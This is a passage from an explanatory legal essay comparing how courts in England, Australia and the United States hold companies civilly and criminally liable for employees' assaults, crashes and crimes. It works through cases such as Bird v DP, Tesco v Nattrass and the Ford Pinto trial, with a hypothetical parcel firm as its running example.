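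The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed these decisions. It accepted that an elder's relationship with the organisation was akin to employment, so the claim failed only because the rape was not closely enough connected with his role. He was not doing anything as an elder when he attacked her, and he was mainly abusing his position as her friend. The court thought it unrealistic to suppose that he never took off his "metaphorical uniform" among members of the congregation. His role was a "but for" cause of the rape, since she would not have been there without it, but that was not enough to make the organisation liable. The judges also contrasted the attack, a shocking one-off, with the gradual grooming in some child abuse cases. As a final check, they considered whether the organisation ought to bear the risk as a cost of its activities, and decided it should not. Its ability to pay was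 not a reason to extend the law.

English courts therefore apply the same test to a punch, a data leak and sexual abuse. Since 2020, they have looked more closely at what the employee was doing for the employer at the time, which brings the English test closer to the American test of purpose.

### Priests and app drivers

In many assault cases the attacker is not an employee. Courts in England, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore can still hold an organisation liable if its relationship with the attacker is akin to employment, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025). Australia's highest court, the High Court, rejected that approach in *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), where a priest had sexually abused a child while doing pastoral work for the Catholic Diocese of Ballarat. The bishop had appointed him, but he was neither an employee of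 the diocese nor its agent.

Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 326* (2024) summarises the reasons. Five of the seven judges held that vicarious liability in Australia had always required employment, that extending it would create "uncertainty and indeterminacy", and that any change was for legislatures. They admitted that the rule might seem harsh. Justice Jagot agreed with the result in a separate judgment. Justice Gleeson would have extended vicarious liability to relationships akin to employment and called the decision "a missed opportunity". But she too would have found the diocese not liable, because in her view the priest had taken advantage of his role and had not committed the assaults in the course of it.

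In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Yuvaraj on Undue Judicial Restraint in Bird v DP* (2026), the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the majority was too cautious, overstated the danger of uncertainty and was wrong to set policy aside.

Some legislatures have since changed the rule for child abuse. The Australian Capital Territory did so in 2025, according to National Secular Lobby's *Can a church be held liable for abuse* (2026), an explainer from a campaign group. Victoria followed in February 2026. Rooney and Tallboys's *Vicarious Liability Legislative Reform in Victoria* explains that an institution there is now liable for a child's abuse by someone akin to an employee if the role it gave him supplied the occasion for the abuse and he used that occasion to commit it. Courts may consider whether he had authority over the child, the child's trust or the ability to become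 intimate with the child. The law applies to past abuse, but not to abuse by independent contractors. Courts may also set aside some settlements that victims accepted after *Bird*.

Western Australia has also acted, but Queensland's parliament voted down a similar bill on 17 November 2026. The government argued that the bill risked legal uncertainty and long lawsuits for victims, according to AAP News' *Government defends its rejection of sex abuse bill*. A parliamentary committee had complained that the bill gave too little guidance on what "akin to employment" meant. A lawyer for victims called the result a "jurisdictional lottery".

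Meanwhile, the High Court of Australia itself gave victims another way to recover in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), a case about a priest who assaulted a 13-year-old boy in 1969. The majority held the diocese directly liable because it had taken on responsibility for the boy's care and kept that duty whoever did the work. It overturned an earlier ruling that such a duty could not cover an intentional crime. The victim could therefore recover from the diocese even though, after *Bird*, it was not vicariously liable for the priest. But he had to show that the diocese had assumed this special responsibility for him, which would be much harder for a customer at a parcel counter to show.

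The most prominent recent US case on these questions involved Uber, which treats its drivers as independent contractors. A passenger, then 19, alleged that her driver had raped her during a trip in Tempe, Arizona, in November 2023. Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case* (2026) reported that a federal jury in Phoenix found Uber liable on 5 February 2026 and awarded her $8.5 million. Her lawyers had asked for $144 million, according to the broadcaster KRDO.

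The jury found that the driver was Uber's "apparent agent", which means that Uber had led the public to reasonably believe he was acting for it. A business that does this can be liable as if the person were its agent, whatever its contract with him says. The passenger had pointed to Uber's advertising of safe rides. The jury rejected her claims that Uber had been negligent and that its product was defectively designed, and it awarded no punitive damages. It had heard evidence on both sides about Uber's care. ABA Journal's *$8.5M jury verdict awarded in Uber driver sexual assault trial* noted that Uber's lawyers said the driver had passed several background checks, and he had five-star ratings. But JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026) reported that the company's risk-scoring system had rated the trip 0.81 out of 1 and that Uber had sent the driver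 without a warning.

The verdict shows that a company can owe millions for an assault even if the jury does not find it negligent. It is weaker evidence about the scope of employment, because a jury does not give reasons, its verdict does not bind other courts, and Uber said it would appeal. Uber's liability also differed from ordinary respondeat superior because it depended on how Uber had presented its drivers to passengers. The Australian judges in *Bird* treated liability through an agent's apparent authority as separate from vicarious liability.

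The case was the first federal test of about 3,000 similar lawsuits. In 2025, Uber had won a comparable trial in a California state court, where the jury found it negligent but did not find that its negligence was a substantial factor in the passenger's harm. By October 2026, passengers had won both completed federal trials, according to Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026). Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* reported that Uber settled the next case, brought by a woman from Texas, just before opening statements.

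### The depot guard under each test

Larkfield's guard is an employee, so the customer does not need any of these extensions. But the three tests can give different answers, depending on why the guard threw the punch. The table gives the likely result on four versions of the facts. "Yes" means Larkfield is vicariously liable.

| What happened | Purpose | Enterprise risk | Close connection |
|---|---|---|---|
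| He hits the customer to stop him leaving with a parcel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He loses his temper at an insult during the quarrel | Doubtful | Yes | Probably yes |
| He sees a personal enemy at the counter and attacks him | No | No | No |
| He sexually assaults a customer while searching her | No | Courts differ | Probably yes |

**The parcel.** If the customer tries to leave with a parcel he has not shown to be his, the guard is protecting the goods in Larkfield's care. The guard uses far too much force, but on Larkfield's behalf. Quarrels over parcels are typical of a parcel depot, and guards are there to stop people from taking them.

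**The insult.** Suppose instead that the parcel stays on the counter, the customer calls the guard an idiot and the guard hits him. Under the purpose test, this looks like the assault by the porter who could not bear to be told to say "excuse me". The customer's lawyer would look for evidence of a mixed motive, such as the guard shouting "get out" as he swung. A jury could find for either side. The guard's purpose matters much less under the enterprise-risk test, because a business that employs guards to face angry customers should expect one of them to lose his temper now and then. *Carr* and the Canadian factor of friction and confrontation both support the customer. In England, the customer would rely on *Mohamud*, which the Supreme Court distinguished in 2020 but did not overrule. His claim is if anything stronger than the one against the petrol station attendant's employer in that case,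 because keeping order is part of a guard's job.

**The enemy.** Suppose the man at the counter is having an affair with the guard's wife. The guard recognises him and breaks his jaw without mentioning parcels. The guard is not trying to serve Larkfield, and the risk comes from his marriage, as in Friendly's example of the seaman who shoots his wife's lover. An English court would probably treat the attack as a private vendetta. It does not help the victim that the guard was on duty, in uniform and on the premises, or that the two would not have met that morning if the guard had not had the job.

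If the guard picked a quarrel over the man's identity papers only as an excuse to hit him, the result should not change. If the quarrel was genuine but turned violent because of the old grudge, the purpose test favours the victim as long as the guard partly meant to enforce Larkfield's rules, and the other two tests probably do as well.

If a Larkfield guard who is authorised to search people leaving the depot uses a search to commit a sexual assault, the victim's claim against Larkfield fails under the purpose test, because the guard was not serving any purpose of Larkfield's. Courts that look at enterprise risk are divided. In 2000 a California appeal court held that a private security company was not vicariously liable for a guard who had stopped a motorist and raped her. A Canadian court would give more weight to the power Larkfield gave the guard. In England, the victim could argue that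 the assault was interwoven with an authorised search, much as the warden's abuse was interwoven with his care of the boys. The victim could also argue that the guard, unlike the elder in *BXB*, was on duty and using his employer's authority.

A victim whose claim fails under all these tests can still sue the guard. The victim can also sue Larkfield for its own negligence in hiring or supervising him if, for example, it knew he had attacked people before.

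## When a company can be convicted in the United States

American law has two main rules for attributing an employee's crime, such as the depot guard's assault, to a company like Larkfield Parcels. Federal courts and some states attribute any employee's crimes to the company, however junior the employee, on conditions borrowed from respondeat superior. Other states follow the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. For many crimes, it requires the involvement of the board or a senior manager. Assaults and road accidents mostly fall under state law, so the state rules matter more for the guard and the driver, but much of the reasoning behind those rules comes from federal cases.

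### The federal rule

Federal prosecutors must normally prove that an employee or other agent of the company committed a crime within the scope of his employment and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Scope of employment means roughly the same thing here as in tort law.

The benefit requirement resembles the purpose test for an employee's assault. Dervan (2011), in *Reevaluating Corporate Criminal Liability*, cites the Justice Department's statement of the requirement and notes that a company is not liable for a crime that benefits only the employee. But, as in tort, mixed motives are enough. If a Larkfield manager bribes a customs officer to release parcels faster, Larkfield can be guilty even if he mainly wanted a bonus, and even if the bribe gains the firm nothing. If he steals the parcels to sell for himself, Larkfield is not guilty, because it is a victim of the crime.

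The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), a case about a discount on shipping sugar. For most of the period at issue in 1904, the railroad's published rate from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. The managers who set its freight rates agreed that a Detroit dealer would pay only 18 cents, partly to keep the dealer from sending the sugar by water. The shippers paid the full rate and later claimed back the difference. The Elkins Act of 1903 had made such rebates a crime so that everyone would get the same rates. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager on six counts. The trial court fined the manager $1,000 a count and the railroad $18,000 a count, or $108,000 in all for the railroad, although the rebate on the first of those counts was only $1,524.99.

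The railroad argued that the fine would really fall on innocent stockholders who had no chance to defend themselves. It also argued that neither the stockholders nor the directors had authorised the rebates, and that they could not have done so because nobody in a company has the power to authorise a crime on its behalf.

The court upheld the conviction. Justice Day began with tort law, under which a company already had to pay for wrongs that its employees committed for its benefit in the course of their work, even against orders. He wrote that punishing the railroad for its managers' rebates went "only a step farther". Critics have long disputed how small that step was, but Day's main reason was practical. The laws against rebates had failed while only individuals could be punished, because the railroads got the benefit. Companies carried on almost all interstate commerce, so if they were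 immune, Congress would lose its only effective means of control. Day saw no difficulty in treating the managers' knowledge and purposes as the railroad's. He quoted a textbook's argument that if a company can level mountains and run trains, it can also intend to do so. He said little about the stockholders. He accepted that there were some crimes a company could not commit, but did not list them.

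The court decided only that Congress could pass a law like the Elkins Act, which stated that an employee's act within the scope of his employment was also the railroad's act. Most criminal statutes have no such clause, but later courts applied the rule to them anyway. Open Casebook explains that almost all federal criminal statutes apply to any "person", and that courts now presume this includes companies.

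### Orders against the crime

In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), the Ninth Circuit applied the rule to the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, which does not say whether a company answers for what its employees do against orders. Hotels, restaurants and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, had set up an association to attract conventions. The association asked suppliers to contribute an amount equal to 1 percent of their sales to member hotels. The hotels agreed to buy less from any supplier that did not pay, which was an illegal boycott.

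Western International Hotels, not Hilton, brought the appeal. Its president testified that the boycott was against company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant said that they had twice told the hotel's buyer to stay out of it. The buyer admitted this, but said he had threatened a supplier anyway out of anger and "personal pique" towards the supplier's representative.

The court held that these orders were no defence. Competition crimes usually raise profits, and in a large, decentralised firm it is hard to find out who was responsible. Employees under pressure to make money are unlikely to take a general instruction to obey the law very seriously. The court added that a company could not escape liability by giving orders without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". However, federal law has no general defence even for a company that enforced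 its orders strictly. According to Dervan, a company can be guilty of a junior employee's crime even if it had expressly forbidden the crime and its own effective compliance programme had caught him.

If the buyer threatened the supplier out of personal dislike, he may not have been trying to benefit the hotel. The trial judge had told the jury that an employee must act "in the corporation's behalf", and the company did not challenge that part of the instruction, so the appeal court did not have to decide the point. A jury could easily have found mixed motives, since the threat also helped a scheme that the hotel had joined.

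### Adding up what employees know

In a large firm, the knowledge that a crime requires may be split among several employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit approved a partial solution called collective knowledge.

Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government within 15 days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough went to the same branch 31 times, each time handing a single teller two or more cheques for less than $10,000 each and leaving with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

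The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeals court called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". Large companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work, and in the court's view that should not allow them to plead ignorance.

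The jury could combine what different employees knew, but not what they intended. The offence had to be wilful, so the jury also had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker, and nobody asked whether the bank should report him. The prosecution might therefore have won without combining employees' knowledge. Yet the jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers and convicted only the bank. Not all courts accept that employees' knowledge can be combined, and Open Casebook notes that they have given different answers even in civil cases.

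Suppose a federal law made it a crime to knowingly send out a van with faulty brakes. A Larkfield mechanic knows that a van's brakes are faulty, and a dispatcher who doesn't know this sends it out. On the First Circuit's approach, Larkfield knew that it was sending out a van with faulty brakes, even though no employee did. If the law punished only wilful violations, that knowledge would not be enough to convict Larkfield unless it had been flagrantly indifferent to whether its dispatchers learned of faulty brakes.

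### The Model Penal Code and the states

Under section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code, the rule depends on the crime. A company can be convicted of a minor offence, or of a crime in another statute that the legislature plainly meant to apply to companies, if any employee committed it on the company's behalf and within the scope of his job. Many of these are regulatory offences. A company can also be convicted of failing to perform a duty that the law places specifically on companies.

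For most other crimes, including homicide, assault and theft, the prosecutor must prove much more. Under the test quoted in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, the board or a "high managerial agent" must have "authorized, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated" the offence. New Jersey's criminal code (2024) defines a high managerial agent as an officer, or anyone else with enough responsibility that their conduct "may fairly be assumed to represent the policy of the corporation". A Larkfield director would qualify and a guard would not. It is arguable whether the manager of a large depot would.

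The Code also has a due-diligence defence for some of the offences that any employee can commit for the company, and New Jersey has a version of it. The company must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the high managerial agent responsible for that part of the business used due diligence to prevent the offence. The defence is not available for offences of absolute liability, which require no fault. It also does not apply when the prosecutor relies on a senior manager's involvement, since a manager who ordered or tolerated a crime was not trying to prevent it. Under such a rule, the hotel company in Portland could have argued that the warnings to its buyer were enough, though a jury might have expected somebody to check whether he followed them.

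States have adopted, changed or ignored these provisions. Under Tennessee's statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Corporate Liability*, a company is generally guilty only if its board or a high managerial agent committed, authorised, commanded or "knowingly tolerated" the crime. For a misdemeanour (a less serious crime), it is enough that any employee committed it within the scope of his job and on the company's behalf. Oddly, this could make Larkfield harder to convict when the injury is worse. If the guard gave the customer a black eye to stop him leaving with a parcel, the firm might well be guilty of a misdemeanour. If he broke the customer's jaw, the charge could rise to a felony, and the firm would be guilty only if a senior manager was involved.

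Massachusetts's rule is closer to the federal one. The prosecutor must prove that an individual committed a crime while engaged in particular business of the company, and that the company had given him authority to act for it in that business. The state's highest court has refused to require proof that managers took part in the crime, approved it or knew of it.

### The driver and the guard

Ordinary carelessness is seldom a serious crime, because serious crimes generally require at least recklessness or criminal negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. A criminally negligent person fails to notice such a risk, and the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. If Larkfield's driver missed the red light because he was looking for a house number, he probably committed only a traffic offence. Larkfield still owes damages, but the prosecutor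 has no serious crime to attribute to it.

The answer may be different if the pedestrian dies, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Angelo Todesca Corporation* (2006) illustrates. In December 2000, a paving company's driver was reversing a dump truck at a road-widening site when he ran over and killed a police officer who was directing traffic. The truck's reversing alarm had been missing for weeks. The driver had noted this in his daily safety reports, but the company's mechanics had no spare, and the company kept using the truck. In Massachusetts, a driver who causes a death on a public road through ordinary negligence, the same standard as in tort, commits a crime. The jury convicted the company of that crime but acquitted it of involuntary manslaughter, and the company was fined $2,500.

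On appeal, the company argued that a corporation cannot "operate" a vehicle. The court upheld the conviction by four votes to three. The majority pointed out that a corporation cannot physically serve alcohol to minors or bribe officials either, yet Massachusetts courts had convicted companies of both. The driver's violation of the company's safety manual, which required an alarm on every truck, was evidence that he had been negligent. The dissenting judges thought he had not been negligent, because he had reported the missing alarm, told the officer that he was about to reverse, and backed up at two or three miles an hour.

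Unlike in a civil claim, the officer's own carelessness made no difference unless it was the sole cause of his death.

The guard's punch is clearly a crime, so the question is whether it can be attributed to Larkfield. If he hit the customer to stop him leaving with a parcel, he meant to benefit the firm, and a court that attributes any employee's crimes to the company could convict Larkfield. If he attacked a personal enemy, the charge against Larkfield fails because he did not mean to benefit the firm. If he lost his temper at an insult, the result is as doubtful as under the purpose test in tort. The enterprise-risk test would help the customer in some civil courts, but it does not help a prosecutor who must prove that the guard meant to benefit the firm.

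Under the Model Penal Code, Larkfield would not normally be criminally liable even for the punch over the parcel, because no senior manager was involved. It could be liable if a director knew that guards at the depot regularly beat customers and let the beatings continue.

The table shows whether a court could convict Larkfield of something more serious than a traffic offence, assuming the prosecutor can prove the facts.

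| What happened | Any employee's crime can count | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| The driver carelessly runs a red light and injures the pedestrian | No | No |
| The pedestrian dies, and the state makes it a crime to kill by careless driving | Yes | Only if the statute plainly covers companies |
| The guard hits the customer to stop him leaving with a parcel | Yes | No |
| He does so after a director has tolerated earlier beatings | Yes | Probably yes |
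| The guard attacks a personal enemy | No | No |

### When a death leads to a charge against the company

Massachusetts punished one driver's ordinary negligence because its statute on fatal driving allowed it to. More generally, prosecutors can charge a company over a death by showing that it ran its work recklessly or with criminal negligence. Suppose Larkfield's directors learned that the brakes on its vans were failing but put off repairs to save money, and one of the vans then killed a pedestrian. Both rules would probably attribute the decision to Larkfield, because the directors made it themselves for the firm's benefit. It would be harder to prove that the directors knew enough about the danger, and that ignoring it was bad enough to be a crime.

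The best-known American prosecution of this kind failed. On 10 August 1978 a van hit the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto near Goshen, Indiana, and the car caught fire. Judy Ulrich (18), her sister Lyn (16) and their cousin Donna (18) died of their burns. *Corporate Homicide* records that a grand jury indicted the Ford Motor Company the following month on three counts of reckless homicide and one of criminal recklessness.

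Pulaski History's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025) reprints press reports of the trial, which began in the small town of Winamac in January 1980. The court could fine Ford at most $30,000, but the company reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defence. The prosecutor had a trial budget of $20,000. Ford had more to fear from the damages claims that a conviction would encourage than from the fine. It also objected in principle that such prosecutions would "wipe out the basic distinction between civil wrongs and criminal offenses".

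The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, argued that Ford knew the fuel tank was unsafe and sold hundreds of thousands of Pintos anyway. His main witness, the former senior Ford engineer Harley Copp, testified that people in a Pinto could survive being hit from behind at 40 to 50 miles an hour without serious injury, but that to save money Ford had designed the tank to withstand only 20.

Ford's lawyers replied that the Pinto was much like other small cars of its day, and a former head of the federal road safety agency agreed. They also disputed the speed of the crash, which mattered because a fire after a harder impact would be weaker evidence that the tank was unsafe. A hospital orderly testified that Judy Ulrich had told him before she died that her car was standing still when the van hit it. The prosecution claimed that the difference in speed was only 15 miles an hour, but the defence evidence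 made that unlikely, according to an article on the Cato Institute's website.

The law also narrowed the case. According to WRTV's *1980* (2020), Indiana had allowed prosecutors to bring such charges against companies only since 1977, and American criminal laws cannot punish conduct that came before them. Ford had designed and built the car years earlier. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) explains that the judge limited the question of recklessness to whether Ford had been too slow with a recall in the 41 days before the crash, so the jury was not deciding whether the original design had been reckless. Cosentino complained that the judge had excluded important parts of his evidence.

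The jurors first voted eight to four for acquittal. After deliberating for 26 hours, they unanimously found Ford not guilty on 13 March 1980. Some said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was a safe car but found the evidence too weak to convict. According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto*, jurors thought that Ford had been negligent but was not guilty under the homicide statute.

Newspapers treated the trial as a landmark, although it was not the first time prosecutors had accused an American company of homicide. In *New York Central*, the government's lawyers had already cited a case about deaths that resulted from too few life preservers. The Indiana case was new because prosecutors tried to convict a manufacturer over a product it had sold. According to the article on the Cato Institute's website, the prosecution "should never have been brought at all". Becker, Jipson and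 Bruce (2002) interviewed 22 participants, observers and experts for *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* and concluded that the case had influenced the development of corporate liability despite the acquittal. Their interviews are evidence of how people close to the case remembered its importance two decades later, but they cannot show how many prosecutions it inspired.

Plaintiffs did recover money from Ford in civil suits over Pinto fires, though not always large sums. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages over another Pinto fire, and the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. A civil suit that followed the Indiana acquittal brought each plaintiff $7,500 later in 1980, according to Pulaski History.

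## When a company can be convicted in Britain and elsewhere

American federal courts attribute almost any employee's crime to the company if the employee meant to benefit it. English judges have done something similar mainly for strict liability offences, which require no mens rea. In 1902, for example, they upheld a grocery company's conviction because a worker in its Richmond shop had sold butter that was not what the customer asked for. According to *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, an academic critique of a recent reform, the Lord Chief Justice thought the question of the company's liability was much the same as in a civil claim against an employer.

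For crimes that do require mens rea, English courts used a much narrower rule, the identification doctrine, under which a company was guilty only if one of the few people who directed it was guilty. Parliament changed the rule in two stages, in 2023 and 2026, largely because it made big companies so hard to convict.

### Why a shop manager was not the company

The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. In September 1969 a pensioner went to a Tesco shop in Northwich, Cheshire, to buy washing powder. A poster in the window offered it for 2 shillings and 11 pence, a shilling below the usual price. The reduced packets had run out, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones the evening before without telling the manager. The manager, Mr Clement, wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book that morning without checking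 the shelf. The pensioner had to pay full price and complained to an inspector. Magistrates fined Tesco £25 and costs for a misleading price indication.

The offence required no mens rea, but the statute gave Tesco a defence if it could prove that someone else was at fault and that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco blamed Clement. It had sent him on a six-day management course, and a branch inspector visited his shop every week. An area controller, a regional director and the board ranked above the inspector. The magistrates accepted that this was a good system, so the result depended on whether Clement's carelessness counted as Tesco's own.

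The House of Lords held that it was not, and allowed Tesco's appeal. Lord Reid said that a person who really controls a company "is acting as the company" rather than on its behalf, so if his mind is guilty, so is the company's. He had in mind the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, and anyone the board had given full discretion to run part of the business. Clement managed about 60 staff but took orders from above. Lord Morris called him "a cog in the machine", and said that respondeat superior applied in the civil courts "but not generally in our criminal courts".

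The prosecution had warned that this would hold a shop in Oxford Street to a lower standard than a village shop. Lord Reid replied that Clement was the equivalent of the village shopkeeper, and the authorities could have prosecuted him too. But the two businesses would still be treated differently. If a village shop is a company and its owner-director forgets to take down a poster, the company is guilty along with her. A manager at any of Tesco's hundreds of shops could make the same mistake without making Tesco guilty. Within six weeks an MP complained that nobody had expected a large concern to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister declined to change the law.

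The decision is easier to defend on its own facts. Tesco had to prove its system was good, and Lord Reid said a "paper scheme" would not be enough. He also doubted that punishing an employer that had done everything possible would make it do more. But courts applied the same reasoning to crimes that require mens rea, where the company had to prove nothing about its system. If no directing individual was guilty, the prosecution failed, however badly the company ran its business.

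The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against the operator, P&O, collapsed in 1990 because the prosecution could not prove gross negligence by any one person senior enough to count as the company. By contrast, the first English company convicted of manslaughter, in 1994 after four teenagers drowned on one of its canoe trips, was a small outdoor-activities firm whose managing director ran it himself.

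Even a chief executive might not be senior enough. In 2018 the High Court refused to revive fraud charges against Barclays over money it had raised from investors in 2008. Prosecutors relied on the alleged acts of some of its most senior executives, but the judge held that they were not the bank's "directing mind and will" for those deals. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* explains that such people need full discretion to act independently of the board in the matter at issue. (No court convicted any of the executives.)

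### The senior manager rule

Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced a wider rule for listed economic crimes, such as fraud, bribery and money laundering, that senior managers committed on or after 26 December 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that section on 29 June 2026 and extended the rule to every offence in the United Kingdom. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within "the actual or apparent scope of their authority", the organisation commits it too.

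The statute defines a senior manager as an individual who plays "a significant role" in "the making of decisions about how ..." of an organisation's work should be managed or organised, or in actually managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of it. A person's job title does not decide whether they meet this definition. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm briefing, suggests that regional managers, heads of divisions and senior finance and personnel staff could all qualify.

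Large firms keep some of their old advantage because of the word "substantial". The manager of Larkfield's only depot would be running a substantial part of its business, but a manager with the same job probably would not be if Larkfield had 200 depots. Clement, who ran one of Tesco's several hundred shops, would probably not count as a senior manager today.

**What counts as authority.** A company can be convicted even if it did not authorise the crime. According to the government's explanatory notes, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK businesses face higher risks under extension to corporate criminal liability rules* (2026), the act need only be of a type that the manager was authorised to do, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do. Their example is a chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances, since making statements about the finances is part of the job.

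Apparent authority comes from contract law, where it protects outsiders. Suppose a board privately forbids its managing director to order goods worth more than £500. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can still hold the company to a £600 order, because managing directors usually have the power to place one. The academic critique casts doubt on using this idea in criminal law, since many crimes do not depend on anyone's trust in the manager's authority. According to the critique, the rule is also unclear for managers who disobey direct orders or act purely for themselves. Some contract case law holds that an agent who abuses his power for his own ends has no actual authority, but criminal courts may not follow it.

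Section 250 does not require the manager to have meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May point out that a company could in theory be guilty of a fraud in which a manager stole the company's own money. Having good preventive procedures is no defence either, so Tesco's training courses and weekly inspections would not protect it from conviction for a senior manager's crime.

**How far the rule reaches.** The rule can produce odd results. If the directors tell a senior manager to close a deal by one o'clock and she speeds down the motorway to make it, the company may be guilty of speeding. In another example from the critique, a manager marries a business rival, with the board's approval, to cement ties between their firms, but turns out to be married already. It is hard to see how the company could commit bigamy, as it has no spouse. A company cannot be convicted of murder, because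 it can be convicted only of offences punishable with a fine and the sentence for murder is always life imprisonment.

A more serious problem is that the offender's rank makes a difference to victims. Suppose a doctor at a private clinic sexually assaults patients while pretending to examine them. The clinic is guilty of sexual assault if he is also a senior manager and the court treats the assaults as a way of carrying out examinations, but not if he is a junior doctor. The critique argues that a patient could reasonably conclude that the law cares less about an assault by a junior doctor. It argues instead for a general offence of failing to prevent employees' crimes, which would cover deliberate crimes only if they were meant to benefit the company.

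Since 2004, French law has held companies liable for a wide range of crimes committed on their behalf by an organ or representative. The critique reports that French records show about 200 convictions of companies in 2000 and 5,000 in 2015. The change in the law was probably not the only cause, but the figures suggest that a broader rule can lead to more convictions. The effect of a broader rule in Britain is not yet known. Slaughter and May reported in May 2026 that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version, and Willkie's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) described the test as still untried that August.

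### Corporate manslaughter

Parliament had already dealt with deaths separately. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which took effect in April 2008, prosecutors no longer have to find one guilty person at the top. They must prove that:

1. the organisation owed the victim a duty of care under the law of negligence
2. the way it managed or organised its activities breached that duty and caused the death
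3. the breach was gross, meaning that the conduct fell "far below what can reasonably be expected"
4. the way senior management ran those activities was a substantial element in the breach

Suppose Larkfield's finance director cuts the repair budget, its operations director does not read the reports of failing brakes, and several depot managers sign inspection sheets for vans that nobody has inspected. One of the vans then kills a pedestrian. Perhaps none of them was negligent enough to be guilty of manslaughter individually. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* explains that a jury may add their failings together and judge the organisation as a whole. The directors' failings must be a substantial part of the total, but need not be gross on their own. If only the depot managers were at fault, Larkfield would not be guilty.

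Jurors must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, how serious that failure was and how great a risk of death it created. They may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure. A victim's own carelessness is no defence. But the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007) say an organisation is not liable if it had reasonable safeguards and somebody died anyway.

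Convictions remain rare. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) describes several recent ones, including that of Greenfeeds, which was fined £2 million in 2022 after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed. The judge found that the company had "simply ignored" repeated warnings. It also lists a guttering firm, two waste firms, a nursery and UK Athletics, the sport's national governing body. All are far smaller than Tesco. Large firms may have better safety systems, but the senior-management element also makes them harder to convict, because their directors are further from the work that kills people.

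The 2026 Act may have opened another way to convict a company over a death. If a senior manager at a well-run ferry company gets drunk, presses the wrong button and leaves the bow doors open, the company may not be guilty of corporate manslaughter, because the disaster resulted from one person's blunder and not from how senior management organised the work. But the manager could be guilty of the older offence of gross negligence manslaughter, and Kingsley Napley argue that section 250 would then make the company guilty of it too.

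But the 2007 Act abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies. Under section 250, an organisation commits any offence its senior manager commits, and it is unclear whether this has revived the abolished offence. Courts are usually slow to read general words in a later Act as undoing a specific rule in an earlier one, so the ferry company would have a good argument that it has not.

### Failing to prevent a crime

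A second group of offences covers crimes by junior staff and even outsiders. A company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery (under a 2010 Act), help with tax evasion (under a 2017 Act) and, since 1 September 2025, fraud. The prosecutor must prove that an "associated person" committed one of the listed crimes, but not that any manager knew. An associated person is someone who was performing services for the company or on its behalf, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary and sometimes a contractor. For bribery and fraud, that person must also have meant to benefit the company or, for fraud only, one of its clients.

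The company then has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures against bribery, or reasonable procedures against tax evasion or fraud. For tax evasion and fraud, it can instead prove that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. A crime does not prove that the procedures were inadequate, because even good ones sometimes fail. The government advises firms to assess their risks, train their staff and check that their controls work.

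The fraud offence applies only to large organisations. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, a firm must meet at least two of three conditions: a turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Suppose Larkfield has a turnover of £50 million, a balance sheet of £12 million and 400 employees. It meets the first and third conditions, so the offence applies. If a depot clerk secretly adds weight to customers' parcels so that Larkfield can charge more, he commits fraud for the company's benefit. Larkfield is guilty unless it can show, for example, that it audited the scales and investigated complaints about overcharging. If the clerk keeps the extra money, Larkfield is not guilty of this offence.

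This design means a court does not have to decide whose mind counts as the company's. It also gives the company a reason to look for wrongdoing, whereas under the identification doctrine directors were safer if they did not know about it. But none of the three offences covers careless driving or assault, so none applies to Larkfield's driver or guard.

### The driver and the guard in England

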